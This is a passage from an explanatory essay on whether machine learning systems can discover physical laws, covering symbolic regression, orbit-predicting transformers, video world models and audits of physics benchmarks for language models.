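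Udrescu and Tegmark tested the program on 100 equations from the *Feynman Lectures on Physics* and 20 harder ones from other textbooks, and its results were the best at the time. It found all 100 of the Feynman equations, while Eureqa, a commercial program that improves formulas by mutation and selection, found 71. Of the 20 harder equations, it found 18 and Eureqa found 3.

The data were much cleaner than laboratory data. For each equation, Udrescu and Tegmark generated 100,000 rows from the formula itself, usually with inputs between 1 and 5. AI Feynman could recover the gravitation formula only when random errors were no larger than about one part in 100,000, while Huygens's sea-voyage pendulum was accurate to roughly one part in 2,000. Udrescu and Tegmark also chose the right variables for each equation and listed their units. In some cases, such as E = ħω, which gives the energy of a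 particle of light, the units alone determined the formula.

### From real orbits to a force law

*AI Feynman* showed that a neural network can help a search for formulas by supplying missing data. *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (2022) applied a related idea to real observations. A graph neural network learned to reproduce 30 years of trajectories of the Sun, the planets and the large moons, with each body as a node and each possible interaction between two bodies as a link. Symbolic regression then searched for a formula for the part of the network that computed the interactions, a much smaller problem than explaining whole orbits. The formula it found was equivalent to Newton's law of gravitation.

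The method also estimated the masses of the bodies, much as BACON.4 had assigned a specific heat to each liquid. People again supplied part of the physics, because they built into the network the assumption that bodies act on one another in pairs. Without such a structure, a network may predict well but yield no law. This happened with a transformer, the type of network used in language models, that was trained on orbits. Some researchers think AI discovery is moving away from explicit laws.

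In *AI-Newton*, Fang, Jian and colleagues (2025) tried to build in less prior knowledge. Their system starts without knowledge of physical laws and defines its own concepts as it works through mechanics experiments. It recovered Newton's second law, the conservation of energy and the law of gravitation. As with BACON, these laws were already known, so the people running the system could recognise a correct answer.

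### Language models and remembered formulas

Language models can also search for equations. Given a description of the problem, they propose a formula as code, fit it to the data and revise it. Their scientific knowledge improves their proposals but makes the old tests unreliable, because a model trained on the *Feynman Lectures* may produce the right equation without using the data.

*LLM-SR* (2024) tested for memorisation using perplexity, which is lower the more predictable a text is to a model. Given only the scientific context, a language model had far lower perplexity on the Feynman equations than on equations from newly written problems, which suggests that it had memorised many of the Feynman equations.

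*LLM-SRBench* (2025) set 239 problems in physics, chemistry, biology and materials science that a model could not solve by recalling a textbook formula. Some rewrite a known equation in an unfamiliar form. For instance, the pendulum formula could be rearranged to give the length of the string. Others combine known terms with invented ones, so the complete equation appears in no book.

Researchers disagree about how much this rules out. *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression* (2026) treats results on the benchmark as evidence of genuine discovery from data. *A-SR* (2026), which uses the same benchmark, is more cautious because a rewritten equation can keep recognisable pieces and a problem's description can hint at its answer. This caution seems justified, since anyone who remembers the pendulum formula can rearrange it in two lines of algebra.

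### Real data and altered laws

A more secure test is to change the law itself. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier benchmark, NewtonBench, in which gravity might weaken with the distance to the power 1.5 instead of 2, so a model that relies on memory will get it wrong. The paper's own benchmark, SciLaws-Bench, combines altered laws with problems from current research. Its 118 problems cover six disciplines and are based on 381 papers and about 8 million data points.

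The first test checked what the models remembered. Each model was given only the variable names and had to write the best published formula. All fourteen models did this for 11 of the problems, and none did for 46. Claude Opus 5.5 remembered the most, at 44%.

Each problem then has two versions. In the "real" version, the model receives the research data and proposes a formula. Huang and colleagues score the formula's fit on held-out data, with 50 for the best published formula and 100 for perfect prediction. They separately score its scientific validity as the percentage of conditions from the literature that it meets, such as behaving properly at known limits.

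The "parallel" version adds new terms to a published formula, fits the altered formula to the real data, and uses it to run a simulated experiment with realistic noise. The model starts with no data and chooses its own measurements, which BACON could not do. It scores 50 for finding the published form and 100 for finding the complete altered law.

| Score out of 100 | Fit to real data | Scientific validity | Altered law |
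|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 51.3 | 82.9 | 72.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 50.1 | 81.8 | 58.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48.9 | 80.8 | 58.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 46.1 | 74.6 | 50.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 20.6 | 56.0 | 33.5 |

On average, the best models fit the real data about as well as the best published formulas, and sometimes better. GPT-6 clearly beat the published formula on 59% of the problems where no model remembered the formula, and on 36% of those where every model did. Well-known formulas are probably harder to improve.

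GPT-6 recovered the complete altered law in 42% of the problems, far more than most other models. The average across models was 12 to 13%, whether or not they remembered the published formula. On the Beer–Lambert law, which describes how light weakens as it passes through a material, all fourteen models found the published form but none found the added terms. Memory therefore helped them find the familiar part of a law but not the new part. The models ran at a medium reasoning setting with at most 30 steps, so they could probably score higher.

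A formula's fit to the data was a poor guide to its validity. When Huang and colleagues compared pairs of models on the same problem, the model with the better fit had the more valid formula in 53.6% of cases (counting ties as half), barely better than chance. In a nuclear physics problem, one model's best-fitting formula contained a resonance (a sharp peak in the response at a particular energy) that does not exist.

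The models also had trouble choosing between their own formulas. Several of the weaker models tried formulas about as good as the leaders' during their searches but submitted worse ones. In another experiment, GPT-5.4-mini chose among five of its own answers to a problem. In 60% of these choices, it rejected an answer that was at least as good as the one it chose in both fit and validity, and better in at least one of the two.

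## Predicting motion without finding the law: orbits and video

Kepler's ellipses predicted where Mars would be, but nobody could use them to work out the tides or the fall of an apple. Newton's law of gravitation gave the same orbits and also explained the tides and the apple. A neural network that learns only to predict motion might learn something like Kepler's ellipses or something like Newton's law, and we could not tell which from accurate predictions alone.

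### Ten million solar systems

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested this with a transformer. They used Newton's laws to simulate 10 million solar systems, each with a star and one to ten planets. The simulation ignored the planets' pull on one another because planets are so much lighter than their star. Each system became a list of positions, a week apart in half of the systems and six months apart in the rest. The transformer had to predict the next position from the earlier ones.

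Vafa and colleagues turned positions into tokens, much as a language model does with words, by dividing each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each about 1.4% of the Earth–Sun distance wide, and giving every bin its own token. The transformer had 109 million parameters, far fewer than current language models have, and was trained on 20 billion tokens.

On solar systems the model had never seen, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position. Its average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that repeats the planet's last position when predicting one step ahead, and about 1,000 times smaller when predicting a hundred steps ahead.

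### Testing what the network assumes

Anyone who generalises from a few examples has to assume something about the rest. A physicist who is told the force on a planet at ten points of its orbit assumes that the force depends on distance and fills in the other points. Machine learning researchers call a tendency to make certain assumptions an inductive bias. Vafa and colleagues reasoned that a network that had learned Newtonian mechanics would generalise as a Newtonian physicist does, and designed the inductive bias probe to test for this.

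In Newtonian mechanics, six numbers describe a planet and its star at any moment: two for the planet's position relative to the star, two for its velocity and two for the masses. The probe combines these into a single value using random weights. Vafa and colleagues trained a copy of the transformer a little further on 100 examples of orbits with their values, so that it would predict the value for other orbits. They did this with 100 sets of examples, producing 100 slightly different copies.

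Vafa and colleagues then compared pairs of new orbits. If two orbits have nearly the same six numbers, any such value will be nearly the same for both, so each copy should give similar answers for them. If the six numbers are very different, the answers should usually differ too. For comparison, they trained a simple model, called an oracle, that received the six numbers directly. A transformer that generalised from the Newtonian description would separate each pair of orbits about as much as the oracle did.

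The model fell far short, often giving similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in nearly the same state.

Similar tests on the board game Othello suggest that such networks learn only what they need to make their predictions. One network was originally trained only to predict legal moves, which it did almost perfectly. When it was further trained to draw the board, it often drew the wrong one, but the wrong board allowed exactly the same legal moves as the right one.

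### The formulas in place of Newton's

Vafa and colleagues also trained the transformer to predict force. They gave it the correct force at 1% of the points on the orbits of our solar system's eight planets. Its predictions for the remaining points were poor, even though the true force always points toward the Sun.

They then trained it on the strength of the force in about 10,000 simulated systems and ran symbolic regression on five random samples of its predictions. Newton's law would have come out as m₁m₂/r², where r is the distance.

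| Sample | Formula that best fitted the transformer's forces |
|---|---|
| 1 | [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Three of the five formulas do not contain the distance. The values of those three vary by less than a factor of two, whatever the masses, while the true force on a planet changes about 20,000-fold between the smallest and largest orbits in the simulation.

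Symbolic regression always returns a formula, so the transformer probably doesn't follow the ones found here. They are better seen as evidence that no simple law describes its predictions. When Vafa and colleagues ran the same search on an oracle that knew the true state, the search found Newton's law in all five samples.

Newton's law appears many times in the text used to train general-purpose language models, so Vafa and colleagues tested three of them, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions of a planet orbiting a sun, along with the force at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the rest. The prompt did not say that the numbers were forces.

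A physicist who guessed this could finish the task with a calculator. In the sample prompt, the number is 2.908 × 10⁻⁵ when the planet is at (−26.06, −7.01). Multiplying it by the squared distance from the sun, 728.3, gives 0.02118. If the force follows Newton's law, this product is constant along the orbit. At the last position, (−20.28, −15.66), the squared distance is 656.5, so the number should be 0.02118 / 656.5, or 3.23 × 10⁻⁵.

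The language models mostly did badly. An earlier version of *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) reports that the formula m₁ fitted the answers of both o3 and Gemini, and 1/(m₂ − 0.50) fitted Claude's. Both formulas depend only on a mass, so they would keep the force constant along an orbit. But the test used only five solar systems, and the forces differed far more between systems than along any one orbit, so such formulas could fit most of the variation. Language models have also improved since, as GPT-6's results on altered laws show.

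### Was the test fair?

One objection is that the transformer lacked information that the oracle had. A planet's mass cancels out of its own motion, as the pendulum's does, so nobody can learn it from an orbit around a much heavier star. But the force and the values in the probe both depend on that mass.

Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by revealing the force at two points in each test system, which is enough to fix the masses' contribution. They also trained a second transformer on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, where both bodies move and their motion reveals the masses. The results barely changed, and the new formula was m₁/eʳ. The problem also doesn't affect the arrows for our own planets, because the forces on each orbit were scaled to a maximum of 1.

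In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) also object that giving every bin its own token discards geometry. Before training, two neighbouring bins are as unrelated as two random words, and the network has to learn from examples that they are close. When they examined the released transformer, they found that it had learned this only roughly. A circular orbit became a fuzzy cloud in the network's internal numbers. A network that cannot measure distances accurately has little chance of finding a law that depends on distance.

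They therefore trained new transformers that took coordinates as ordinary numbers. At first, small errors built up quickly and the predicted planets fell into the sun or flew off to infinity, but adding random noise to the training data fixed this. They still had to decide how many past positions to give the network.

| Past positions | How well force can be read from the network | How well the ellipse can be read from the network |
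|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

A score of 1 would be a perfect reading. The network computed the force when given two positions, but when given a hundred it fitted an ellipse and continued the curve, as Kepler would have.

We can see why by working out one step. For a short time step, the next position is close to twice the current position, minus the previous one, plus the acceleration times the square of the time step. Suppose a planet moves in a circle of radius 1 with an acceleration of 1, and we record its position every 0.2 units of time. It is now at (1, 0) and was at (0.980, −0.199). The first two terms give (1.020, 0.199). The acceleration points at the star and adds (−0.040, 0), which gives (0.980, 0.199), the correct position to three decimals.

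A network given only two positions can hardly predict well without computing that last term, which is Newton's law. So this network did recover the underlying structure, but much of the credit belongs to the people who knew that two positions are enough. They also gave every star the same mass, which makes the force depend on position alone. The graph network that rediscovered gravity from real orbits had similar help, since its designers built Newton's laws of motion into it.

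The two papers also use different tests. Liu and colleagues looked for force inside the network, while Vafa and colleagues looked at what the network did with a new task. The results can differ because a network can contain a quantity without using it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that someone has to know which quantity to look for. They also found that the ellipse-fitting networks made better long-range predictions, because errors in the data affected them less. Training a network only to predict orbits does little to move it from Kepler's ellipses to Newton's forces.

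### Motion that fits two laws

Sometimes no learner can identify the law from the data. Yuan and Liu (2026), in *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?*, compare gravity, which weakens with the square of the distance, with a spring-like force that grows in proportion to the distance. We can choose units in which both forces equal 1 at a distance of 1. An object moving in a circle of that radius then follows the same path at the same speed under either law, so we cannot determine which law applies from any recording of it, however long and accurate.

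We can tell gravity from the spring by releasing the object from rest at a distance of 2. Gravity pulls it inward with an acceleration of 1/4 and the spring with an acceleration of 2, so a short measurement is enough.

The simulated solar systems contained enough information to distinguish gravity from a spring-like force. Both can produce elliptical orbits, but a spring-like force would put the star at the centre of the ellipse instead of off to one side, and every orbit would take the same time. The transformer predicted well without extracting this information.

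*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lets language models carry out their own experiments in 22 simulated worlds with unfamiliar physics, such as invisible particles or a force that changes sign over time. In each round, a model places test particles, chooses when to measure them and receives their positions with slight noise. At the end it submits a program that predicts the motion and an explanation in words, and it passes only if both are good. The best of eleven models passed about half of the worlds. The models consistently failed where something was hidden, such as an unseen type of particle. The model with the most accurate predictions did not give the best explanations, and it gained less from extra rounds.

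In *Can LLMs accelerate science?*, the programmer Pavel Panchekha describes a test closer to Kepler's own problem. Panchekha gave ChatGPT Pro about 15,000 simulated sightings of a sun, a Mars-like planet and a pole star, labelled as data from a "nanocircuit". After 67 minutes, the model had found the planet's period and tried combining two circles, roughly as Copernicus did, but it never reached ellipses. This was a single trial with a misleading label, so it is weak evidence of what the model could do with correctly labelled data. The trial does show how much it helped BACON to be given the right two columns of numbers.

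### Generated video and filmed experiments

The orbit networks received coordinates, so somebody had already reduced each planet to a point and put the star at the origin. Networks that learn from video start from something closer to sensory experience, without formulas or labels. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) express a common hope about such systems in *Aligning Perception, Reasoning, Modeling and Interaction*: that perceptual grounding supports causal reasoning, which in turn makes prediction possible. Harnad's plan for grounding symbols also began with the senses.

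One way to test the hope is to compare a video generator's prediction of what happens next with film of the real event. *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (2025) introduced Physics-IQ, a benchmark of 66 experiments in solid mechanics, fluid dynamics, optics, thermodynamics and magnetism. The researchers filmed each experiment twice from three angles, producing 396 eight-second videos.

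In the procedure that *GEOPHYS* (2026) describes, some generators receive the first three seconds of a film and have to continue it, while others receive only one frame. A person picks that frame so that the event is set up but has not happened, such as when the first domino has tipped but not yet touched the second. A program marks the pixels that change in the generated video and in the real one, then compares where, when and how much they change. A fourth measure compares the two videos pixel by pixel. Two takes of the same experiment never match exactly, so a score of 100% means that the generated video differs from the real one only as much as two real takes differ from each other.

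None of the first models tested reached 30%, and a model's score was unrelated to how realistic its videos looked. Some of the shortfall comes from the design, because a single frame does not show how fast anything is moving. A generator that starts from a ball in mid-air can't determine whether the ball is rising or falling.

The benchmark had other faults. *Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, 2026) audited it, refined 57.6% of the samples and improved 34.8% of the written prompts. When six generators were tested on both versions, the agreement between the two rankings was 0.46 on a scale where 1 means identical, which corresponds to about four of the fifteen pairs of generators swapping places. The low scores are therefore more trustworthy than any claim that one generator understands physics better than another. Developers still use the test. *Cosmos 3* (2026), for example,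 chose it because it scores only physical accuracy.

Newer generators do better, although on a different measure. *Physics Question Scene Graph* (2026) breaks each prompt into questions about the objects, actions and physics in the resulting video. Sora 2 scored 0.95 for objects, 0.75 for actions and 0.69 for physics, and Veo 3 scored 0.98, 0.78 and 0.68. Both were well ahead of the open models in the comparison, and both nearly always showed the right objects but were less reliable on actions and physics.

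### Surprise at impossible events

Requiring a video generator to get every pixel right may be too strict a test of physical understanding. Psychologists use a less demanding test with infants. They show a baby a possible event and an impossible one, such as a toy vanishing behind a screen, and measure which the baby looks at longer. Longer looking suggests that the event violated an expectation.

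*Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025) applies this method to V-JEPA, a video network from Meta. V-JEPA turns the frames so far into an internal description and predicts the description of the coming frames, rather than their pixels. The distance between the predicted and actual descriptions measures surprise. The network passes if surprise is higher for the impossible video than for the matching possible one. On IntPhys, a test with simple computer-generated scenes, V-JEPA scored about 98%, where guessing would score 50%. Its training included no explicit rules that objects persist or can't pass through one another.

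*IntPhys 2* (2025) made the scenes harder, with moving cameras, shadows and more natural obstructions. People still answered almost perfectly, while most models scored close to 50%. In one example that V-JEPA got wrong, a ball rolls behind a screen and, in the impossible version, fails to reappear. V-JEPA's surprise rose when the ball first entered the scene, but when the ball should have come out, its surprise was no higher for the impossible video than for the possible one. The network had 20 frames spread over almost 200, and apparently could not retain information about the ball for that long.

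Results since then are mixed. *LeWorldModel* (2026) reports that a network trained on simple simulated scenes was consistently more surprised when an object jumped to a random place. Such a jump is an easy violation, though, because detecting it doesn't require remembering anything out of sight. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026) argues for measuring where and when in a video the surprise occurs, since one total for the whole video can hide this. For example, a flickering shadow could give a network the right total.

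The amount and kind of video may also matter. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) tested V-JEPA-style training on footage from head-mounted cameras worn by young children, and the resulting performance on IntPhys 2 was limited. As the title suggests, this may be because children also learn by pushing, dropping and grasping things. But the footage was also a small sample of what a child sees, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

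### What a camera leaves out

In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) tested networks that learn to control a simulated object, such as a pendulum, and, as part of that, to predict how it will respond. They had each network predict its own internal state many steps ahead from a known series of actions, then compared the prediction with the state the network formed when it observed the same events.

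Two of the three types of network could solve the tasks despite predicting poorly, even a few steps ahead. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider removed the parts of one of them that had learned directly from reward, so it had to plan with its predictions alone. The versions trained on images then controlled the pendulum much worse. A larger version of this network, trained on exact positions and speeds, showed no relation between task performance and prediction accuracy across 30 tasks.

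The networks that saw images were especially poor at estimating velocity. A pendulum passes through the same angle twice in each swing, once in each direction, so a still image cannot show which way the pendulum is moving. A network can work out velocity by comparing frames, but training does not guarantee that it will. Mass and force are harder still, because a lead ball and a wooden one painted to match look the same until something pushes them.

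Video gives a network a causal link to physical objects, which Bender and Koller's octopus lacked. V-JEPA's results suggest that this link is enough to learn that objects persist, at least in simple scenes. But the quantities in Newton's law are more like temperature, which people could establish only by experiment. A network that only watches video can use the results of experiments that other people have filmed, but it cannot choose the next experiment.

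## Language models on physics problems with known answers

A textbook problem removes much of the work that the orbit and video networks had to do, because someone has already modelled the situation and made sure that one answer follows. Language models can also draw on centuries of written physics, yet for several years they scored badly on tests made up of such problems.

In *Physics* (2025), Feng, Zhao and colleagues tested leading language models on 1,297 university-level problems, and the best model, o3-mini, solved 59.9%. In *Can Theoretical Physics Research Benefit from Language Agents?* (2025), Lu, Jin and colleagues concluded that the models had gaps in physical intuition and reliable reasoning that better prompts could not close.

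Later tests, such as CritPt, were harder. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, more than 50 physicists wrote CritPt's 71 unpublished challenges, which resemble small research projects. Experts spent over 40 hours on average reviewing each one. In 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 32.3% on CritPt. Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, did no better, as the physicist John Sous points out in *Is Physics Dead?* (2026).

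Physicists who used these models in their own work thought more highly of them than the scores suggested, so Sous and his colleagues checked the tests.

### Re-marking six tests

In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) audited six benchmarks. Three of them, UGPhysics, PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, use questions from existing exercises and exams. Experts wrote new questions for the other three: CritPt, CMT-Benchmark (on the theory of solids and liquids) and the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam. The audit covered only questions in plain text with one final answer.

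For four of the benchmarks, the team ran GPT-5.6 Sol and collected the 250 questions on which the benchmark's own grader had rejected every attempt. Physics PhD students then looked at the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, and chose one of three explanations:

- **Benchmark error:** the question is ambiguous or incomplete, or the reference answer is wrong.
- **Grader error:** the question and reference are sound and the model's answer is correct, but the grader rejected it.
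- **Model error:** the question and reference are sound and the model's answer is wrong.

The team then discarded the faulty questions. For CritPt and CMT-Benchmark, specialists checked every question, including those the model had answered correctly, and repaired the faulty ones where they could. The specialists had to sketch their own approach before looking at any reference solution. CritPt's official answers are not public, so they derived the answers themselves.

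Finally, the team reran the models on the corrected questions with a new grader, a language model that judges whether two answers are equivalent. The table gives GPT-5.6 Sol's average score over several attempts and the number of questions.

| Benchmark | Original score | Questions | Corrected score | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UGPhysics | 83.0% | 100 | 92.1% | 82 |
| PHYBench | 26.5% | 100 | 90.2% | 87 |
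| PRISM-Physics | 13.0% | 100 | 94.6% | 74 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (physics) | 47.3% | 202 | 78.7% | 116 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 61.0% | 50 | 87.2% | 49 |
| CritPt | 32.3% | 70 | 87.5% | 54 |

The two scores in each row come from partly different questions. This matters most for Humanity's Last Exam, where the team removed 86 questions, all of which the model had failed. Deleting 86 failed questions from a set of 202 raises a score of 47.3% to about 82% without any change in the model's answers. The improvement is therefore only as reliable as the judgement that those questions were faulty.

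On CritPt, the repairs explain little of the rise, because GPT-5.6 Sol scored 82.6% on the unrepaired versions of the 56 challenges that the specialists reviewed. The choice of those 56 does not explain it either. Even if the model had originally failed all of the other 14, its original score on the 56 would have been only about 40%. Most of the difference must come from how the two groups ran the test, such as the tools they gave the model, the reference answers or the grading. Ansari and colleagues suspect the grading but could not check it, because CritPt's public results do not show which answers the original grader rejected.

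Some independent evidence supports the higher figure. Anthropic had experts correct 31 of CritPt's problem statements, and its model Claude Fable 5.1 then scored 88.4%. The corrected test is still hard for weaker models. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 54.6% and the small open model Qwen3.8-27B scored 28.2%, though both worked without tools.

### Who was wrong

Across the six benchmarks, the reviewers identified 308 errors. They attributed 194 to the benchmark, 95 to the grader and 19 to the model.

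| Benchmark | Benchmark error | Grader error | Model error |
|---|---|---|---|
| UGPhysics | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| PHYBench | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (physics) | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 30 | unknown | 2 |
| CritPt | 21 | unknown | 5 |
| Total | 194 | 95 | 19 |

The last two benchmarks are not quite comparable with the rest, because the specialists counted every faulty question in them, including any the model had answered correctly.

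One of the grader errors concerned a problem much like ISAAC's. Three identical balls touch each other on a smooth surface, with a rope around them at the height of their centres. A fourth ball of the same weight P rests on top and pushes them apart. What is the tension in the rope?

Each lower ball carries a third of the top ball's weight, P. The line between the centres of the top ball and a lower one slopes so that the sideways push is 1/√2 of the downward push, or P/(3√2). The rope pulls each lower ball inwards along two sides of a triangle, with a combined force of √3 times the tension. The tension is therefore P/(3√6), or about 0.136P, which was the model's answer. The reference answer was √6P/18, which is equal. PHYBench's grader scores a formula by how closely its written form matches the reference, and it gave the model zero.

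For decades, computers have been able to check whether two such formulas are equal, so this was a failure in the part of physics that is easiest to automate. It happened because the grader compared how the formulas were written instead of checking whether they were equal.

Some of the faulty reference answers would have failed a quick intuitive check. One question in Humanity's Last Exam asks for the ratio of two quantities, each of the form 1 − cos θ. A cosine is never greater than 1, so neither the quantities nor their ratio can be negative, but the reference answer was −√2. The model's answer, 2 − √2, is correct.

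Two reviewers examined 196 of the 250 rejected answers to decide whether the model, the question or the grader was at fault. They disagreed on 56, which a third reviewer settled. Most of these disagreements were about whether to blame the question or the grader, but 22 were about whether the model was at fault. Even if all 22 had counted against the model, it would have been wrong in at most 34 of the 250 cases, or 14%.

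The reviewers had also seen the model's answer and a preliminary review written by AI, either of which could have swayed them. In these four benchmarks, nobody reviewed the 252 answers that the graders had accepted, so the audit would have missed any case where the model matched a wrong reference answer. The exact counts are therefore uncertain, but only a very large bias could turn 19 model errors into a majority.

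### Why physics questions leave things out

Most of the errors were in the questions or their reference answers, even though experts had written many of the questions. Specialists found faults in 21 of the 56 CritPt challenges they reviewed, although each challenge had already received an average of 40 hours of review.

One of the 21 is about the Kitaev honeycomb model, a simplified magnet in which spins sit at the corners of a honeycomb pattern and each interacts with its three neighbours. Every interaction has strength 1. The task is to find how many states share the lowest energy, how many of those belong to a certain class, and what that energy is to three decimal places.

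Physicists commonly write a spin either as a Pauli matrix, σ, with measured values +1 and −1, or as a spin operator, S = σ/2, with values +½ and −½. The energy of each link depends on the product of two neighbouring spins. If both spins point the same way, the product is 1 in the first convention and ¼ in the second. With the interaction strength fixed at 1, every energy in the problem is therefore four times as large in the first convention.

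The number of lowest-energy states is the same either way, because multiplying every energy by four does not change which states are lowest. But the question that asks for three decimal places has two correct answers, one four times the other. The specialist fixed it by writing out the formula for the energy in terms of σ. The factor of two between Huygens's pendulum period and ours comes from the same kind of ambiguity.

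The person who wrote the question probably did not notice the gap, because everyone within a research group uses the same convention. A paper would normally define its symbols early on, but a test question presents the calculation without those definitions.

Questions can omit conditions as well as conventions. In a CMT-Benchmark question about the Ising model, another simplified magnet, one option depends on the magnet being a one-dimensional chain, which the question never states. Another option says that the "correlator" of two distant spins, a measure of how closely they are related, shrinks to zero with distance. But if an outside field lines up all the spins, even distant spins agree, so the ordinary correlator settles at a constant value. Only the remainder after subtracting that constant shrinks to zero, and physicists use the same word for both. After the specialists added the missing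 conditions, the correct options changed from (a) and (c) to (a), (b) and (c), and the model chose exactly those.

In some cases the reference answer repeated a textbook rule without its condition. According to textbooks, a mass on a spring returns to its resting position fastest with a particular amount of friction, called critical damping. One UGPhysics question was whether a mass with less friction could ever return more quickly. The reference answer was no, but GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered yes. When released from one side, a critically damped mass creeps towards its resting position without ever quite reaching it, while a mass with little friction passes through that position after about a quarter of a swing. The textbook rule is about settling without overshooting, a condition missing from the question.

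ISAAC's programmer had to deal with similar gaps in the 1970s, when a textbook did not mention that the man was standing on the ladder. Any reader can infer this from everyday knowledge. Gaps in research-level questions are harder because only specialists know the possible ways to fill them, and two of these may be equally good.

### Three mistakes that persisted

After the corrections, Ansari and colleagues looked at the 45 questions that GPT-5.6 Sol answered correctly at most once in four attempts and described three recurring kinds of mistake.

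The model sometimes answered a question related to the one asked. One problem asks for the sum of the symmetry factors of three diagrams in quantum field theory. A symmetry factor corrects for counting equivalent arrangements more than once. All four attempts found the right factors, 48, 16 and 128, which add up to 192, but the model then added their reciprocals and answered 35/384. Physicists usually divide each diagram's contribution by its factor, so the sum of the reciprocals is the more familiar quantity. In another problem, about light from a sodium lamp passing through two slits, all four attempts used the wavelength that the question had explicitly excluded.

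**Overlooking allowed cases.** A CMT-Benchmark question includes the claim that a certain material is a superconductor, meaning that it conducts electricity without resistance. The question allows the parameter t, which sets how readily electrons hop between atoms, to be zero. At t = 0 the electrons cannot move, so the material cannot conduct. All four attempts treated the claim as true. In a CritPt problem, all four attempts left out the complex phase of certain parameters, and one explicitly assumed that the parameters were real. This removed contributions that could change the sign of the result.

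All four attempts at a problem about an exploding projectile applied a valid law about the centre of mass where its conditions do not hold.

A simple version shows how this happens. Suppose a shell is at the highest point of its flight, 20 metres above level ground, and moving horizontally at 20 metres per second. With g as 10 m/s² and no air resistance, it would fall for 2 seconds and land 40 metres further on if it stayed whole. Instead, it explodes into two halves. One gains an upward speed and the other a downward speed, each of 15 metres per second, and both keep their horizontal speed.

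One tempting argument is that the forces of the explosion act only between the two halves, so they cannot change the motion of the centre of mass, which must still come down 40 metres further on. Because the halves have equal mass, the average of their landing points should then be 40 metres.

We can check this by working out when each half lands. The height of the lower half after t seconds is 20 − 15t − 5t², which reaches zero at t = 1. The height of the upper half is 20 + 15t − 5t², which reaches zero at t = 4. Both halves move horizontally at 20 metres per second, so they land 20 metres and 80 metres further on, and the average is 50 metres.

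The law is correct while both halves are in the air. After 1 second, they are at heights of 0 and 30 metres, and the average of 15 is the height the unbroken shell would have had. The ground then stops the lower half, and this outside force makes the centre of mass leave its old path while the upper half flies on for another 3 seconds. The landing points average 40 metres only under some further condition, such as both halves landing at the same moment.

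In a problem from theoretical physics, three of the four attempts mistakenly copied a minus sign from a published calculation of a related but different quantity, for which the sign was right.

Redish and Kuo's students made much the same mistake when they used the photoelectric formula where it no longer applied. Like them, the model used a correct law without checking that its conditions were met.

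### Fifty unpublished problems

A model may remember the answers to published questions, as it may with the Feynman equations. Kagan-Kans (2026) recounts in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* how Suvrat Raju, a theoretical physicist in Bengaluru, avoided this by testing a model on a problem he had solved but never published. The model got it wrong but did better than he expected. Raju and his colleagues then asked other physicists for similar problems.

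*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 research-level problems from 11 areas, including fluid flow, bacterial populations, particle physics and black holes. Chandra and colleagues estimate that a world expert would need up to a day for a typical problem, and a physicist from a neighbouring field considerably longer. Most contributors adapted a problem from one of their recent papers, changing it enough that nobody could guess the new answer from the old one. Chandra and colleagues kept problems that the agents could solve, because they wanted a fair sample of research calculations instead of a set of problems designed to make the agents fail.

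Chandra and colleagues avoided PHYBench's grading trouble by asking for numbers. For instance, one contributor asked for a formula for the rate at which axions, hypothetical particles, turn into light inside a solid. The team added values for the axion's mass and speed and the solid's properties, and asked for the rate in two cases. An agent can write the formula in any form and still get the same numbers.

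Each agent attempted the full set once with web access and once without. Both times, it could write and run its own code.

| Problems solved out of 50 | With web access | Without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

GPT-6 Astra's run with web access cost less than $3 per problem. Differences of a few problems in the table mean little, because an agent's score can change when it repeats the same test. GLM appears to do better without the web mainly because, in its run with web access, it made a sign error early in a set of four linked problems and carried it through the whole set.

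The gap between the columns is small even though some problems require formulas from particular papers and one is barely readable without the paper that defines its notation. Agents without web access solved many of these problems, so the underlying models must have learned much of the physics literature in training. That knowledge is a legitimate advantage, but it makes it hard to tell how much of a solution is reasoning and how much is recall. Chandra and colleagues also can't rule out that some problems leaked, because several contributors used AI tools to work out their own solutions.

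### Disagreements with the experts

Chandra and colleagues at first thought that GPT-6 Astra had failed several more problems. When they checked with the contributors, each human solution turned out to contain a subtle error, and the model's answer was right. This may be why Kagan-Kans reports that the model scored nearly 90% on the full set, lower than the final 98%. An automated analysis after the runs also found prompts with unstated conventions, so the graders had to accept more than one answer. The physicists had meant to write verifiable problems, but these prompts had the kind of gap that the Yale team found in CritPt.

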